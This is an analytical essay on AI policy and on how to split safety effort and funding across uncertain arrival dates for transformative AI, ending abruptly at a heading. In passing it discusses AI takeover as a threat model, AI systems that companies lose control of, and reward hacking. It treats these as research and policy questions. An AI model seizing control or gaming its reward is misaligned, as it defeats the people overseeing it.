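The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. It modelled the draft on product-safety law, which places most duties on whoever brings a product to market. The draft's duties depended on what the provider intended the AI system to do. A program for sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness would count as high-risk, while a spam filter would not. An annex listed the techniques that counted as AI.

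A general-purpose language model fits badly into this scheme. Its developer may not intend it for any particular use, but a customer can use it to sort job applications. Member states began to discuss such models later in 2021, and ChatGPT's success after November 2022 made them a central issue. In the final Act, which came into force in August 2024, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that might pose "systemic risk". They also replaced the annex of techniques with a broader definition of AI.

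Much of the Commission's original structure survived. The Act still bans some practices, lists high-risk uses, and requires providers of high-risk systems to document them, check their data and allow for human oversight. The Commission's choices lasted where they concerned uses that worry people whatever the technology, such as deciding who gets a job, but not where they depended on a list of techniques or on each system having a single purpose.

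This result is less reassuring for people concerned about transformative AI, because the Commission's draft of the EU AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the systems most likely to lead to transformative AI. Legislators could add them because the Act was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. If the Commission had finished its draft two years earlier, they would have had to reopen a law already in force.

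### Thresholds for training

Legislators used computing power to decide which general-purpose models needed extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the European Commission can change this figure. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such thresholds are useful because developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, small companies fall well below the thresholds, and models trained with more computing power had generally been more capable.

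The relationship between the computing power used to train a model and the model's abilities soon weakened. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, a month after the EU's AI Act came into force. A reasoning model gets some of its ability from the computing power it uses after training, while it works through a problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that rapid growth in this use would undermine rules based on training thresholds. If a model just below the threshold can solve harder problems when a customer pays for longer answers, a regulator can no longer judge its abilities from the computing power used to train it.

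DeepSeek's R1, for example, is a further-trained version of an earlier model, V3. Lambert reports that V3's initial training took 2.8 million hours of processor time and that the reinforcement learning for R1 took another 147,000. The extra training added only about 5% but produced a much better reasoner. By the usual rule of thumb, V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold. Another 5% barely changes that figure, so the threshold could not separate the two models.

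Training thresholds could regain some of their value. Lambert expects developers to spend a growing share of computing power on reinforcement learning, and says that single experiments on how to scale it up can already take 10,000 to 100,000 processor hours. All of this is training, so a law that counts it would capture part of what makes reasoning models capable. Ord thought the effects were harder to predict if companies use long answers internally to train their next models. But what a fixed threshold measures will keep changing as developers move computing power between stages.

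California's legislature also used a training threshold in SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In *Powerless Predictions*, an essay on AI policy strategy, Leicht attributes the veto partly to the growing imprecision of such thresholds. A year later, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept a training threshold but applied its heavier duties only to companies with large revenues.

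Leicht's wider criticism is that when campaigners for AI safety pushed for new policies in 2023, they planned for that year's politics and technology instead of using their own community's forecasts. They did not expect AI's growing economic value to turn governments against restrictions, which he blames for France causing the international safety summits to fail. They did not foresee that AI safety would become a partisan issue, which contributed to the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after he signed it. They also exaggerated the harm that AI would soon do, and lost credibility when it did not happen.

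Only one of these failures was mainly about how AI works. The others concerned politics and persuasion, so institutions can become unfamiliar as quickly as technology, even though elections come on a fixed timetable. Leicht thinks that campaigners could have anticipated these changes, but that is easy to say in hindsight, and he does not show that a better-informed campaign would have won. Someone who had correctly predicted the political reaction in 2023 might still have been unable to prevent it.

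### Szilard and Asilomar

AI offers only about ten years of evidence, so some researchers have looked for precedents in other fields. A 2013 project on the question "Can we know what to do about AI?" examined earlier attempts to plan decades ahead. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later wrote detailed case studies of the physicist Leo Szilard and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

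Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. He realised that it might make a bomb possible, patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He was right about the principle, but put much of his early effort into beryllium and indium, neither of which works. In 1939, he urged other physicists not to publish their results. A group in Paris refused, but American physicists later held back some important findings.

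Szilard feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1939, he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of this danger and encouraged the United States to begin its own research. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the United States built several and used two against Japan in 1945, after Szilard had petitioned against it. He foresaw the technology early and influenced what followed, but he could not foresee where his influence would lead.

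The Asilomar conference went more smoothly. Biologists had just learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes. They paused certain experiments in 1974. In February 1975, about 140 people met in California and agreed to use stricter containment for experiments with higher estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976, then relaxed them as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Biologists still match containment to risk. But the experiments discussed at Asilomar were already possible, so the conference's success is weak evidence about preparing for a technology decades away.

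### Did anyone have power over steam?

People who work on AI safety and policy early may have less influence than these stories suggest. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel argued that a technology can be enormously important even if no one can do much to improve its long-term effects. It is hard to think of anything a person could have done early in the history of electricity, steel or the steam engine that would have had a lasting and predictably good effect.

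Garfinkel's standard was that early work has lasting influence only if events could go either way and the result then persists in a way that people can recognise in advance as good or bad. He doubted that AI clearly met this standard. International competition over AI might cause a war, but most wars do not change the course of history for centuries. People might permanently adopt the wrong rules, but apart from the major religions, few choices have lasted that long and had effects anyone could have predicted. The published case for catastrophic accidents depended largely on imaginary systems that suddenly became far more capable than everything else.

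Despite this, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI. He knew of no other field that offered strong assurance of a long-term effect, so he thought a plausible way to help was enough to put AI ahead of most alternatives. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety and governance with the very long term in mind. The field has since grown, which makes the second reason much weaker but does not affect the first.

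A stronger reply is that AI, unlike steam engines, might permanently take control away from the people who built it. Preventing this would meet both parts of Garfinkel's standard, because the loss would last and would be bad in almost any future. But this reply will persuade only people who already think such a loss is a serious possibility, and it does not show that early action would prevent it.

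The history since 2018 answers part of the objection, because it shows that early individuals can affect who builds AI and how. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, who had a great deal of influence. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah went on to help found Anthropic, and Christiano and John Schulman helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT. But Garfinkel's standard also requires the effect to be predictably good, and both Szilard's story and Ngo's criticism support him on this point.

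### Do general ideas outlast detailed ones?

Broad descriptions of problems stayed useful for longer than most detailed solutions. Reward hacking is still a problem, while the proposal to penalise empowerment has had little influence on how developers train language models. The European list of high-risk uses lasted longer than the list of techniques, and Szilard's idea of a chain reaction lasted longer than his interest in beryllium.

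This is partly because broad statements are less likely to be wrong. Almost any learning system could exploit a flawed measure of success, so the warning about reward hacking was bound to stay relevant. But an engineer in 2022 could not have learned from it how to design a better measure. Planners who want their work to be useful in ten years need to do more than choose a vague subject.

Two of the cases also don't fit the pattern. Learning from human preferences was a detailed method with equations, and it lasted. Agent foundations was more general than anything else on the list and has so far found little use. The difference may be in what each required of future AI. Learning from human preferences required only behaviour that people could compare and a system that could learn from a score, and chatbots meet both conditions as well as simulated robots do. MIRI's work on agent foundations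 required AI systems to resemble ideal reasoners closely enough for theorems about ideal reasoners to be useful for real systems. Training thresholds depended on a stable link between training and ability, which held for only a short time.

These are very few cases, and most are well known because of how they turned out. Learning from human preferences gets attention because it led to ChatGPT, while methods from 2017 that failed are easy to forget. Karnofsky's list avoids this problem, but it is short and comes from conversations with specialists who may have shared the same assumptions. The decade was also a fairly easy test, because the game-playing agents developers started with and the language models they moved to are both neural networks that learn from large amounts of data. Christiano's 2016 conjecture about prosaic AGI has held up so far, and even Ngo considers it vindicated. If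 the next decade brings a fundamentally new idea about intelligence, much more of today's work could become useless.

People can also change their account of what a project was for. Garfinkel said in 2018 that a community should worry if its interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing. A funder can always say that a failed programme trained good researchers. This is a fair defence if the funder gave it in advance, as Karnofsky did, but it is less convincing if it was offered only after the original plan failed.

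The hardest thing to estimate is what would have happened without this early work. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper cites experiments from 2011 and 2012 in which systems learned from human rankings, so someone else would probably have adapted the idea to large neural networks before long. A reply in the online discussion *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* argues that effective early safety algorithms in general would probably have appeared later anyway, so their main value lies in speeding up later work and giving researchers practice. If the 2017 paper brought its method forward by two years, it gave researchers two more years to learn how to control language models, but it may also have brought forward ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed.

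## How should uncertainty about the date change where effort goes?

How a funder should divide money between early and late arrivals of transformative AI depends on how much other people will do to prepare for each, as well as how likely each is. Only people who already work on AI safety, or who start very soon, can prepare for an arrival in 2028, whereas an arrival in 2045 leaves time for researchers who are still at school. One extra researcher may therefore make more difference in the early scenario, even if that scenario is less likely. If there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, a fifth of the money may be too little for work on that scenario.

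In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) built two simple models of this trade-off. In his soon scenario, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, by about 2035. In his later scenario, it arrives in the 50 years after that. He left out longer waits because present work would matter less in those cases.

### The value of one more unit of work

Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody has much idea how hard the safety problem is. Suppose solving it takes between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and the total is equally likely to fall between 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Raising the total effort from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds one-third to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another third but takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year adds a tenth as much.

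In this example, the chance of success rises linearly with the logarithm of total effort, *r*. The slope of a logarithm is 1/*r*, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/*r*. If everyone else does twice as much work, an extra researcher raises the chance of success by half as much.

Two other things affect the value of the extra unit. One is the probability *p* that the scenario happens. The other is the relevance *n* of present work, compared with work done just before AI arrives, which allows for nearsightedness. Together they give a value of *p* × *n*/*r* for each scenario. With S for the soon scenario and L for the later one, the comparison is

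v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last fraction has the later scenario on top because more work by others makes an extra unit less valuable.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that the soon scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that total effort on the later problem would be ten times as large. The last two estimates together give an extra unit of work 15 times as much leverage in the soon scenario. Multiplying 15 by 0.22 gives 3.3, so the greater leverage more than made up for the lower probability.

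This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. In the second model, Cotton-Barratt went to the other extreme and assumed that work attracts more work, so that total effort on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done. Suppose they have spent 100 researcher-years on the soon problem and 300 on the later one. One more researcher-year raises the soon total by 1% or the later total by a third of 1%, and the total stays that much higher than it would have been. When success depends on the logarithm of effort, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 or 10,000. The size of the total when AI arrives therefore drops out, and what matters is the effort to date, *h*:

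v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the later problem. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66 as the value of work on the sooner problem relative to the later one, so work on the later problem comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions, and thought the truth lay between them. The second model probably favours later work too strongly, because it lets effort grow exponentially for up to seventy years without levelling off. It also assumes that work on one problem never leads to work on the other. He concluded that the two kinds of work had roughly similar value, with a weak case for doing more on the scenario where AI arrives soon. He also thought people preparing for a late arrival should mainly try to attract others to the field, since their own direct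 results would add little to a large total.

### How fragile the answer is

The table gives the range of estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected, and what the models produce from the lowest, median and highest values.

| Input or result | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort by arrival, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
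| Effort to date, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| First model, v(S)/v(L) | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Second model, v(S)/v(L) | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

In the first model, the lowest inputs make later work about eight times as valuable as work done soon, and the highest make work done soon 153 times as valuable as later work. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since they combine answers that may have come from different people. But Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could change the result from clearly favouring work done soon to clearly favouring later work. The estimates were also made quickly and by few people. Eight people estimated a probability after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other figures without discussion.

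Total effort was the most disputed input, with a 21-fold range, and its effect on the result depends most on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If the value of an extra unit of effort fell with the square root of total effort instead, the tenfold difference in effort would count as a factor of only 3.2, and the median result would drop from 3.3 to about 1.0. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions.

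Uncertainty about total effort also raises the expected value of extra work. Suppose the soon problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 900 researcher-years before AI arrives. The average is 500, but 1/*r* is much larger at 100 than at 900, so an extra researcher-year is worth as much on average as it would be if the total were certain to be 180. Using 500 in the formula would underestimate the value of soon work by a factor of nearly three. Uncertainty about the effort on the later problem raises the value of later work in the same way.

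### The models with 2026 timelines

The probabilities have changed most obviously since 2015, when nearly everyone thought a late arrival much more likely. The following figures, which only illustrate how the models respond, use Ord's 2026 timelines for transformative AI, a somewhat different event from Cotton-Barratt's human-level AI. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, 50% within twelve and 90% within a hundred. Spreading the probability between twelve and a hundred years evenly on a logarithmic scale puts about 60% within twenty years and another 24% in the fifty years after that.

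| Timelines | Soon scenario | Later scenario | p(S)/p(L) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | Within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026 | Within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | 2.5 | 38 | 7.5 |
| Ord, 2026 | Within 5 years | 5 to 100 years | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.86 |

With the original periods and the other inputs unchanged, both models now favour work on "soon" scenarios by a wide margin. But "soon" then includes both 2028 and 2045, which call for quite different plans. Cotton-Barratt set the boundary at twenty years because he thought strategies might diverge there, and he invited readers to move it. With the boundary at five years, the results are close to those of 2015. His cautious case for giving extra weight to an arrival within twenty years now applies in much the same way to an arrival within five.

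The other inputs have changed too. The field has grown since 2015, so an extra researcher now adds less in either scenario, but the ratio between the scenarios doesn't show this. How the ratio has changed depends on future growth. If total effort grows by 10% a year, a scenario in which AI arrives ten years later gets 2.6 times as much work, and if it grows by 25% a year, 9.3 times as much. Replacing the tenfold difference in the last row of the table with these figures gives a first-model result between 1.1 and 4.

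Present work is probably more relevant to the soon scenario than it was in 2015, because researchers can now study systems that may be direct forerunners of transformative AI. The balance of past work between the two scenarios may have changed most. If people have done three times as much work for an early arrival as for a late one, the second model gives about 0.1, or ten to one in favour of work for a late arrival. Researchers could estimate the balance of past work by surveying grants and projects, which would be far easier than establishing the date of transformative AI.

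### What is the future worth in each scenario?

Cotton-Barratt's models assume that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage drops this assumption and separates two ways to improve the long-term future. People can reduce the risk of an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems take control from humanity, or they can improve how the future goes if no takeover happens, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power.

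Forethought sets the value of a future after a takeover at 0 and that of the best achievable future at 1. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *F*, where *P* is the probability of avoiding a takeover and *F* is the value of the future without one. If *F* is 0.25, raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.0025, and it would add twice as much if *F* were 0.5. People working to raise either factor should therefore care about the size of the other.

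To compare *F* across scenarios, two people the note calls Mia and Will estimated the chance of passing four hurdles. First, humanity must avoid extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, and other catastrophes such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. Second, the people in charge need values good enough to lead, after reflection, to a near-best future. Third, society must avoid fixing its values too early. Fourth, groups with different values must manage to strike bargains. Each probability in the table assumes no takeover and success at the hurdles above it. The years in the table are the dates by which AI research becomes fully automated.

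| Estimates by Mia / Will | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| Value of the future, *F* | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

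Mia's estimates imply that the future is 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and Will's imply 54%. Forethought summarises this as 30–50%. Someone who could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

This comparison covers only leverage, so it still has to be weighted by each scenario's probability. If the 2035 scenario were twice as likely as the 2027 one, the break-even point would double, and work for 2027 would have to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as work for 2035.

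Forethought expects the 2027 scenario to go worse because progress would probably be faster once AI systems do all AI research. Better software alone could drive that progress, without new chip factories, so one company or government could pull far ahead before others reacted. A later arrival would give institutions more warning and another eight to eighteen years of progress in science, philosophy and other fields. But it would also mean more years in which AI could help someone make a biological weapon or rival powers could go to war over AI.

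### The assumption about China

The value falls again for 2045 mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by then. Mia gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over all rivals in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. She thinks a dominant China would carry a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. For a dominant United States, she puts that risk at 22%, 10% and 7% in the three scenarios.

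These figures depend on a forecast of politics in two countries two decades ahead. Specialists in the study by Tetlock and colleagues had only slight skill at forecasting border changes over a similar period, and the internal politics of a superpower may be no easier to predict. A reader could also object that a dominant American company or president might not share power more widely than a dominant Chinese government would.

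If extreme concentration of power were as likely under a dominant China as Mia thinks it is under a dominant United States, the chance of avoiding it would be 79%, 92% and 94% in the three scenarios. With her other estimates unchanged, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 would grow from 29% to about 44%, so the preference for 2035 does not depend on her assumption that the risk differs between the two countries. The low value for 2045 depends on that assumption more, because expectations about Chinese dominance also affect the estimates of how likely the people in charge are to have good enough values.

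Forethought calls the note rough and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. Mia describes several of her numbers as guesses she could not easily explain, and the two contributors think 2027 might have come out best if they had done the exercise on another day. Mia's four estimates for 2045 also multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14, and this correction would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. The contributors consider the distinction between *P* and *F* more important than the figures, which is sensible because Will's values for the future are only about a fifth to a third of Mia's.

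### Different advice for researchers and funders

Forethought gives different advice to people who can work on takeover risk immediately and to people who mainly have money to offer. It thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field could plausibly beat the break-even point, and suggests that they focus on the earlier dates. If companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well that quickly, because it takes time to set up new projects and train new researchers.

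Funders would have more opportunities in the 2035 scenario. Organisations could grow gradually, and if progress is slower then, funders may also have a long period when they can pay for many human-level AI researchers that people can still control. This AI workforce would be much easier to expand than a human one, since a funder could run as many copies of a good AI researcher as it could afford.

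A simpler reason for the same advice is that a funder can invest unspent money until 2035, whereas a researcher can't save this year's working hours. But those savings could also shrink. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich in the 2027 scenario because of its investments in leading AI companies. Over a longer wait, a slump in AI could destroy much of that wealth, and funders would then have the least money in the scenario they were saving for.

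Forethought tentatively recommends that people working to improve futures in which no takeover happens focus on later dates, such as 2045. The estimated value of the future is lowest for those dates, but the impact of this work depends on the chance that no takeover happens. Forethought expects that chance to be higher after a longer wait, because more people will have worked on prevention. It could not tell whether people would also be able to improve such futures more by then. They would understand the problems better, but might have less influence over AI developers, especially if governments or Chinese companies had taken the lead. This is the least secure of Forethought's recommendations, because that question remains open and the most distant date is the hardest to foresee.

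### Hedging and betting

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues for hedging against an early arrival by giving early scenarios somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He strongly recommends this to governments, academics and civil society. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient plausible timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

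Ord is less sure that specialists need this advice. He thinks people who work professionally on the AI transition already hedge strongly, and he worries that some have gone from hedging to betting on an early arrival, acting as if it were certain. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at a very early arrival than for work aimed at a late one, but he admits nobody can easily see everything the field is doing.

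In Cotton-Barratt's first model, hedging has a limit because each extra unit of effort on the soon scenario becomes less valuable as more people prepare for it. With Ord's timelines, a five-year cutoff for "soon" and the 2015 median for relevance, soon and later work are equally valuable when the later problem will receive about 2.3 times as much total effort. If the ratio is lower, extra effort does more good in the later scenario. Ord's advice to governments and his worry about specialists can both be right, because a ministry's emergency plans and a laboratory's safety research are different kinds of work, and one may be neglected while the other already receives a lot of effort.

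In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord accepted that preparing for transformative AI to arrive soon has advantages, since the work is more concrete and fewer people have done it. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, although he thought it unlikely. But he rejected blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. One of his examples was a European alternative to American AI development, which would be pointless to start if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

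Ord's solution is for people to specialise. One researcher might plan entirely for transformative AI arriving in 2028 and another for 2040, provided that the field as a whole covers both. Cotton-Barratt had also suggested separate efforts for different dates instead of one strategy for all of them. Each person's plan can then reasonably be quite lopsided, but Ord is concerned about everyone making the same bet.

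The division need not be strict, because some work is useful whether AI arrives early or late. Forethought notes that direct work for an early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. On Ord's timelines, a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no risk of finishing too late. But he also thinks direct work on safety is worth more now than later, because the field is still small, and that this sometimes outweighs the case for long projects.

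People's feelings about being wrong can lead them to do too much or too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. Someone who dreads being caught unprepared may work on nothing else, while someone who dreads a wasted career will avoid that work. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that too few people would prepare for an early arrival, because anyone who spent twenty years on an unlikely scenario would probably look foolish afterwards. A summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing the plan with the least regret, instead of the one with the most impact, as a common mistake.

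### How fast to spend

A foundation also has to decide how much of its money to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists, a movement that tries to use its resources to do the most good, have set aside for AI risk. The funder's aim is to maximise the chance that the arrival of AGI goes well. The model has four parts:

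1. Unspent money grows, at first by 20% a year and later by 8.5%.
2. Spending adds to a stock of research or a stock of influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence.
3. Both stocks lose value as AI changes. Research loses about 3% a year, so half its value is gone after 23 years. Influence loses about 25% a year, and half is gone after less than three.
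4. The two stocks together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

The best spending plan is the one that makes the following sum over all future years as large as possible:

*p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives in year *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it does. The last factor is a discount of about 2% a year for the chance that another catastrophe makes the work useless. The funder starts with $4 billion.

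The table gives the best average share of the money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

All these rates were higher than the community's actual spending rate, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than about 3% a year. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan improved the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms if difficulty was medium and the median date was 2030, but by less than 2% if success was hard and the median was 2050.

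How a problem's difficulty should affect spending depends on when AGI is likely to arrive. If AGI will probably arrive by 2030, a hard problem is a reason to spend faster, because there is no time to save. If the median estimate is 2040 or 2050, a hard problem is a reason to spend more slowly, because small early grants would leave the funder on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. The funder does better to let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part.

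Starting wealth matters for the same reason. With a tenth of the money, the funder saves more and the measure of success falls from 0.32 to 0.09. With ten times as much, it spends faster and the measure rises to 0.67. A higher discount rate also favours faster spending. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* objected that 2% a year was much too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI. A lower figure would strengthen the case for saving.

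Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. In November 2022, he added a simulation that drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges. The best constant spending rate was then 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. He ran few simulations, but the results suggest that a funder who is unsure of the inputs should spend somewhat faster than the community did in 2022, but far below 35% a year.

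The financial inputs soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the community's wealth, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his money, the total would have been $15.3 billion, and growth since 2015 would have been about 6% a year instead of the 20% they assumed. They had already tested growth of 5%, which lowered the best spending rate but left it above the actual rate. The collapse therefore weakened their case for very fast spending but did not overturn their main conclusion.

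In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. If a funder went from near-certainty about medium timelines to near-certainty about short ones, and changed its spending to match, its expected success improved by 40%. The opposite change improved it by only 20%. On these inputs, wrongly assuming that there is plenty of time is more harmful than wrongly assuming that there is little, which supports some hedging towards an early arrival.

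Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is how it handles other people's research. Nearly all progress in the model comes from the funder's own spending. If companies, universities and governments do most of the work, when the funder spends hardly matters, and the funder might achieve more by persuading them to start. This weakness has probably grown since 2022, because AI companies such as OpenAI have expanded their own safety research. To use the model today, a foundation would first need to estimate how much safety work others will do without its money. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave estimates of that figure that differed by a factor of 21.

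## Does uncertainty favour waiting for better evidence?

A foundation could save its money, and a government could delay making rules, until more is known about advanced AI. People who favour waiting disagree about who should wait. The economist Robin Hanson wants most researchers and donors to postpone their work on AI risk, while others mainly want governments to postpone restrictions on AI.

### The case for waiting

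In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson notes that people already live among organisations more powerful than any individual. He argues that society controls firms, cities and nations through law, competition, social norms and politics, rather than by approving each of their actions or studying their motives in detail. A company that loses control of its AI system will lose money and may face lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to prevent this. Hanson therefore sees little need for outsiders to work on preventing it decades in advance.

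In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson gives the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI system to schedule its cars. If the system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Where a loss of control might hurt bystanders, liability insurance could cover their losses. He adds that engineers have usually needed to know a system's details before they could work out how to control it. Money a donor invests now will pay for much more research once those details are known.

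In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that people should build a research field shortly before they need it. He thought it would have been absurd to found one in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Until the need is near, he would keep a small group watching for signs that it is approaching, and he suggested that a dozen people might be enough. He also feared that too many early warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones.

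Hanson allows an exception for a local intelligence explosion, or "foom", in which a small team's AI system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours to months. Nobody could correct a mistake after that, so the safety work would have to be done beforehand. Hanson considers foom unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. He notes that even the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* takes sudden self-improvement much more seriously and calls it "a huge crux".

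Whether progress is sudden or gradual also affects the chance that AI arrives soon. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI depends on a single unpredictable breakthrough, the chance that the breakthrough happens is about 0.5% every year, including next year. If AI takes thousands of small steps and researchers have completed half of them, the chance that they finish next year is close to zero.

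In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. If we instead use Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI, Hanson's rule leads to the opposite advice, because anyone who needs a mature research field by then should be building it now. Hanson's point about small steps depends less on the date. If AI improves gradually, many faults will appear in weak systems before they can appear in powerful ones.

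Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, makes a similar argument with jet engines. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared worries about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He told TIME that airliners became very safe only after decades of careful engineering. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and planes have, but says they will not wipe out humanity. He thinks there is nothing definite to discuss until someone has a "semi credible design".

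The history of jets partly supports LeCun. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, but nobody could have learned from his drawings what would go wrong with the Comet, the first jet airliner. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal. Airlines grounded the planes, engineers found the cause, and designers of later airliners allowed for it. But people could learn from these crashes because each killed a few dozen people and left everyone else free to redesign the plane. LeCun's comparison holds only if AI accidents also leave people able to try again, which his opponents dispute.

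The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address governments more than researchers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that organisations will not trust AI systems with important decisions until they have proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, if a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question.

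Kapoor and Narayanan also object to weighing such a risk by its probability. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but anyone estimating AI risk has neither similar past cases nor a precise model. They also think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They return to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). According to Stephen Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, they object that extraordinary measures respond to anticipated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypass the normal processes of government.

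Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to act in the meantime. They recommend more funding for research on risks, reporting requirements for AI accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers, partly because these would produce better evidence. Their position is therefore closer to "find out first" than to Hanson's "mostly wait".

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

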